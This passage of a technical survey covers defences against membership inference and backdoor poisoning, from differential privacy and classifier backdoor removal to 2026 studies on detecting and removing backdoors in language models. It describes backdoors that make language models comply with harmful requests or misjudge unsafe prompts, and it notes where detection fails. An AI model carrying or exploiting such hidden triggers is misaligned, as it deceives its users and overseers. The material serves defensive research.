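Defences also test what causes the two attacks. If both attacks depend on a network's ability to store information about a few training examples, then limiting that ability should weaken both, even when the network stays the same size.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any training outcome only slightly. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) adapted ordinary training to provide it, in a method called DP-SGD. Each training step has five parts:

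1. Take a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient for each one. The gradient shows how to change the weights to lower the loss on that example.
2. Clip each gradient **g** to a maximum length *C* by replacing it with **g** / max(1, ‖**g**‖/*C*). With *C* = 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise in proportion to *C*.
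4. Divide by the size of the batch and use the result to update the weights.
5. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, which determines the strength of the final guarantee.

An unusual example, such as a mislabelled picture, often has a large gradient, so clipping reduces its influence most. The noise then masks the influence that remains.

The strength of the guarantee depends on two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), and smaller values are stronger. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in one example, *M* the training algorithm, and *S* any set of possible trained models. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, give the definition as

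Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

This leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose that *D* contains a certain patient's record and *D′* does not, and let *S* be all the models that would make an attacker say "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate for that record, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

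Ignoring δ, which is usually tiny, the limits are:

| Epsilon | Highest true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate | At a 0.001% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0027% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.0074% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.055% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 3.0% |

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr explain in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) that the limit differential privacy places on leakage applies to every example separately, including the most exposed one. It also applies to every attack, however many reference models the attacker trains. The limit does not depend on the number of parameters, so it is the same for a huge network trained at epsilon 1 as for a small one. Capacity alone therefore cannot cause leakage, because the training algorithm determines how much capacity each example can use.

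The guarantee is much weaker for groups of examples. For *k* examples, ε becomes *k*ε. Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of giving an attacker's chosen answer to some triggered input. At ε = 1, again ignoring δ, one poisoned example can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, and four can raise it to at most 55%. With five, there is no useful limit. For the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to backdoor language models, the guarantee allows the chance to grow by a factor of e^250, or about 4 × 10^108, so it puts almost no limit on their effect. A useful limit on the combined effect of 250 documents would need an ε of around 0.01, which takes far more noise.

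### Private training against backdoors

Private training can stop backdoors in practice even when its formal guarantee is too weak to rule them out. Razmi and colleagues pasted a small patch on some of the CIFAR-10 images in one class and labeled them as another class. They then trained the final layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet. When half of the class carried the patch, ordinary training gave 91.2% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 98.1%. When a tenth of the class carried it, or about 500 images, DP-SGD at epsilon 2 kept attack success to 1% or less, with 88.7% clean accuracy. At that epsilon, the guarantee allows 500 examples to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^1000, so it does not explain the result.

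In one explanation, described in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), poisoned examples tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, and the gradients point in different directions. Clipping shortens these gradients and noise obscures their direction. This would slow the model's learning of a trigger but not prevent it, which fits another finding by Razmi and colleagues, that attack success at a fixed epsilon rose as they added more poison.

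Two other methods in the same study cast doubt on the idea that the defense works by limiting what the network stores. PATE trains many "teacher" networks on separate parts of the data, and a "student" network learns from their votes. The researchers used 200 teachers with about 200 images each, and kept only images on which nearly all the teachers agreed. PATE's privacy guarantee comes from noise added to the votes, but PATE worked best against the backdoor without that noise. ALIBI adds noise only to the labels, so it does not limit what the network stores about the images. It stopped the attack with 500 patched images at a clean accuracy of 89.5%, slightly better than DP-SGD, in less than half the training time. Weakening the link between the trigger and its label may therefore be enough to stop the attack.

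Earlier studies disagreed about whether DP-SGD stops backdoors, which Razmi and colleagues attribute to differences in training settings. In one of their tests, a low learning rate combined with strong clipping and heavy noise reduced clean accuracy but left the attack fairly successful. Such noise hides a single example much better than a repeated pattern, and Razmi and colleagues suspect that the network could hardly learn the varied normal images but still learned the trigger, which is the same in every poisoned image.

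Private training has drawbacks besides lower accuracy. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), computing a separate gradient for each example is the slowest part of DP-SGD. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the method is sensitive to its settings and can amplify existing biases. Feldman's theory suggests a reason for the bias. If accuracy on a rare group depends on memorizing its few examples, a method that prevents memorization will reduce accuracy most for that group.

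### Cheaper protection against membership inference

Because of these drawbacks, developers often use less demanding measures that have no formal guarantee. Duan and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data lowered attack success against language models, but Hayes and colleagues saw almost no change. With early stopping, wide image networks leaked less than narrow ones of the same accuracy. Shokri and colleagues reduced leakage by hiding the confidence scores, but did not eliminate it. Other forms of regularization are less predictable, and a ridge penalty can increase leakage in some models.

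All of these results are averages over many examples, and an average can hide a severe privacy failure for one person. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical defense that outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the training data and 0 otherwise. It completely exposes that person and protects everyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, no attack on it could have a true positive rate more than 0.002 percentage points above its false positive rate, so the defense would appear almost perfectly private.

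Real networks have a milder form of this problem. Researchers measured how exposed each CIFAR-10 image was, using 20,000 networks that were each trained on a random half of the dataset. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabeled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labeled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land.

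Training thousands of networks for each defense would be too expensive. Aerni and colleagues instead trained 64 per defense and attacked 500 images that they had made as exposed as the worst real ones, usually by giving them random wrong labels. They tuned five defenses to keep test accuracy at 88% or more, and all five failed on these images:

- **Hiding confidence scores.** HAMP, which also trains the network to be less confident, replaces its confidences with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. LiRA caught only 2.1% of ordinary members. An attack that used only the predicted labels for 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image caught almost three times as many, and it did far better on the mislabeled images.
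- **Limiting the fit.** RelaxLoss keeps the training loss above a set level by sometimes changing the weights in the direction that raises it. At a 0.1% false positive rate, attacks on RelaxLoss and HAMP caught at least about 30% of the mislabeled members.
- **Training on synthetic data.** In data-free distillation, a second network learns from the first by using only generated images. It looked like one of the most private defenses on average, but the attack caught 72.2% of the mislabeled members, even though the second network had never trained on a real image.
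- **Learning from networks that did not see the example.** SELENA trains several teachers on overlapping parts of the data, and a final network learns about each example only from teachers that did not train on it. The attack caught 13.8% of the mislabeled members. This rose to 52.7% when each mislabeled image had a correctly labeled copy that was also in the training set half of the time, because the copy passed on what other teachers had learned from the wrong label.
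- **Learning features without labels.** Self-supervised training ignores wrong labels, so the researchers used out-of-place images from another collection. With access to the part of the network that extracts features, their attack caught up to 65%.

The SELENA result is a reason to remove near-duplicates, although doing so would not protect an unusual image that has no copy. Aerni and colleagues did not test early stopping. Of the five defences they tested, RelaxLoss is the most similar to it, because both keep the network from fitting its training data completely. The failure of RelaxLoss therefore suggests that early stopping might also leave the most exposed examples unprotected.

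DP-SGD did much better than the five other defenses, even with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. HAMP did best of the five on the most exposed images, but DP-SGD with an epsilon above 3,000 was slightly more accurate and leaked a tenth as much. A version of DP-SGD with 91% accuracy and an epsilon above 100 million leaked less than a fifth as much as the other defenses of similar accuracy. Four of the five defenses used the same basic network design as DP-SGD, so network size does not explain the difference. Limiting the influence of each example seems to protect the examples that a network would otherwise memorize.

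This protection disappeared when the researchers raised DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%. They suggest, following Feldman, that a network may have to memorize some rare examples to gain the last few points of accuracy. If so, no defence could protect every example without losing that accuracy.

### Finding and removing backdoors in classifiers

A defender with access to the training data can try to find the poisoned examples and delete them. Manoj and Blum prove that this is nearly equivalent to robust training under certain assumptions, but their proof does not supply a practical filter. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, looks for poisoned examples in the activations of a network trained on the suspect data. For each class, the defender averages the activations of all its examples and finds the direction **v** in which they vary most. Each example then gets a score:

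score = (**v** · (activations − class average))²

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

If a share *p* of a class is poisoned and the trigger shifts the activations by a distance *d*, the poison adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance in the direction of the shift. When the ordinary variance is 1 in every direction and *d* is 10, 10% poison adds 9 and stands out, while 0.1% adds only about 0.1 and may go unnoticed. The method can also delete rare clean examples, which might be the ones the network needs to memorize.

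Spectral signatures may also fail when an attacker poisons too much of the data. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) found that the method did not remove a blended trigger from a CIFAR-10 network when 10% of the dataset was poisoned. If all the poisoned images had the same target label, they made up about half of that class. The class average would then lie midway between the clean and poisoned images, and both groups would get similar scores. This may explain the failure, although Sha and colleagues did not test it.

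Neural Cleanse, the trigger search that raised false alarms on public models, requires only the finished model and some clean images. For each class, it looks for a mask and a pattern that minimize

loss for the chosen class on altered images + λ × size of the mask

where λ sets how strongly the search favors small changes. If the search finds a suspiciously small trigger, the defender adds it to clean images with their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. In the same tests, Neural Cleanse removed the blended backdoor but failed to detect three others, including WaNet and an attack that generates a different trigger for each input. The method assumes that one fixed change works on every image, so its success depends on the type of trigger.

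Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean images and then fine-tunes the network, without trying to identify the trigger. If a backdoor occupies spare capacity, its trigger detector may be in neurons that are otherwise inactive, like those that Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign network.

Sha and colleagues argue that fine-tuning alone can remove a backdoor if the learning rate is high at the right times. Their schedule repeatedly raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again, then continues with much smaller peaks. The high rates disrupt the backdoor, and the low rates restore normal accuracy. A blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 still had a 97.8% success rate after 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. The new schedule reduced this to about 8%, no more than expected from a clean network with ten classes, and clean accuracy was 93.7%.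 Removing a patch trigger from a CIFAR-100 network took about nine minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about one hour for Neural Cleanse.

However, the defender needs enough clean data. When the defender had only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, the blended attack still succeeded 95.4% of the time. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 removed almost all the backdoors in this setting, but lowered the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 91.9% to 88.1%.

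Removal also left some trace of the backdoor. When Sha and colleagues poisoned a repaired network again, using the same trigger, the attack reached a 93.5% success rate within two passes over the data. A network that had never had the backdoor needed seven passes to reach a similar rate. The repaired network may have kept some features that detect the trigger, or its weights may still have been close to values that produce the backdoor.

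The same fine-tuning also reduced membership leakage. On a CIFAR-10 network with a patch trigger, a trained attack classifier's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 56.9%. The researchers had expected leakage to rise, because fine-tuning trained the network again on clean versions of the same images. They suggest that it reduced overfitting. Another defense, which tries to make the network unlearn examples it fits suspiciously fast, usually increased leakage. With the blended trigger, for example, it raised the attack's accuracy from 76.5% to 81.5%.

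The fine-tuning schedule could have weakened the two attacks for separate reasons, so the first result does not show that they share a cause. Researchers could test this by applying the same schedule to a network without a backdoor. If leakage falls just as much, removing the backdoor did not contribute to the drop. These figures are also averages, so the most exposed images may have remained as exposed as before.

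### Detecting backdoors in language models

A language model's trigger can be any word, phrase, style or topic, which makes it harder to reconstruct than a patch of pixels in an image. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to test how well a defender can find triggers. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label unsafe prompts as safe, respond negatively, or write negatively about a certain person. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behavior to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

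The most successful method was a simple search. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behavior. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one. They found other strings that made the model misbehave, similar to those that work on models without a backdoor.

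The trigger was always among the candidates in this search, and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender might have neither advantage. The results therefore assume a short trigger of a known type. Searching a list of tokens would not reveal a backdoor that responds to a writing style or to any discussion of a particular person. Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find in one respect, because the model also responds to related phrases. A model trained to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%.

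A high score also does not prove that someone planted a trigger. In one 4-billion-parameter model meant to identify unsafe prompts, 97% of the random tokens changed its answer, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was little evidence that it had been planted. To separate planted triggers from false alarms, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input affects the link between the model's weights and the behavior in question, such as refusing a request. This measure tends to fall sharply when a real trigger is present. Keeping only candidates that lowered it to 80% or less of its usual value removed most of the false alarms and almost none of the real triggers. The researchers had originally set the cutoff at 70%, so the method still needs testing on new models with a cutoff chosen in advance.

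Backdoor strength did not rise steadily with model size, even within the Llama family. The strongest backdoor for mislabeling unsafe prompts worked every time in the 1-billion-parameter model, 15% of the time in an 8-billion-parameter model and 96% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter model, though the three models came from different Llama releases.

Hughes and colleagues also removed parts of the network to test whether backdoors occupy a small, separate part of it. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the success rate of the backdoor that suppresses refusals from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about 75% of their score on a general knowledge test. Removing half of another kind of layer reduced it to 7%, with a similar loss of general knowledge. The backdoor for negative responses was no more fragile than the models' general abilities. Its measured success rate rose to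 between 61% and 81% when the researchers removed 90% of the network, although general knowledge had fallen to chance. The automated judge may have scored the output of a broken model as negative. The results at 50% removal suggest that only some backdoors occupy a part of the network that a defender can remove.

### Removing backdoors through shared mechanisms

Several methods from 2026 avoid searching for the trigger by assuming that different backdoors work in similar ways inside a model. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how a trigger changes a model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, the similarity was still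 0.6 to 0.8. All of these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, so the similar responses may explain part of the similarity.

The defense plants a second backdoor with a trigger that the defender knows, and then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain this trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this also removed the unknown backdoor:

| Unknown trigger | Attack success with no defense | After fine-tuning on refusals only | After planting and removing a dummy backdoor |
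|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The middle column shows that training the model to refuse harmful requests is not enough. A dummy backdoor triggered by one word removed backdoors triggered by style and grammar, so the defender does not need to know the type of trigger. However, the defender does need to know what the backdoor makes the model do, because a dummy that made the model insult its user did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests.

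Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for more specific shared features. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they compared activations with and without each of three known backdoors and found five features that changed strongly for at least two of them. They then blocked these features while training on data containing other backdoors. This reduced the success rate from 89% to 2% for a backdoor that produces harmful advice, and from 100% to about 9% for one that makes the model misjudge sentiment.

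The method was less effective for backdoors that cause refusals, and it barely affected the harmful-advice backdoor in one smaller model (32% before, 29% after). Suppressing the best of the five features in a finished model cut attack success by 96% when the attacker had planted the sentiment backdoor by fine-tuning, but by only 42% when the attacker had edited the weights directly. A classifier that used such features to detect triggered prompts had an AUC of 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, which is too low to rely on when triggers are rare. Mahmoud and colleagues' method can be used without knowing the new backdoor's trigger, but it requires known backdoors similar enough to share the new one's features.

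If different backdoors share an internal mechanism, each new one may need very little extra capacity. In Manoj and Blum's theory, each additional backdoor uses another memorizable set, but the theory does not cover how a network might reuse features across backdoors. Such sharing would help explain why a few hundred examples can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes.

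The defence in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. While training on data that may be poisoned, the defender adds four triggers of their own, each paired with a string of unrelated words. The defender then uses 128 clean examples to train the model to respond normally when these triggers appear. Kim and Lee tested this on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using four types of trigger and two behaviours, rude answers and refusals. The attacks had succeeded 36% to 96% of the time, and the defence reduced this to less than 4% in every case. But after the defence, the larger model followed clean instructions correctly only 77% to 89% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that had never been poisoned.

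Here the defender's triggers produced completely different behavior from the attacker's, but removing them still worked, which it did not in the cross-behavior test by Iwahana and colleagues. This is possibly because the model learned both sets of triggers at the same time. Kim and Lee found that each set could then sometimes produce the other's behavior, which suggests that the model had partly merged them.

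In a smaller model, adding four triggers reduced attack success to 0.5% or less, but with six it was between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee suspect that the model had learned to treat any odd pattern in its input as a trigger, including the attacker's. A defender who does not know the attacker's trigger could not easily tell that this had happened.
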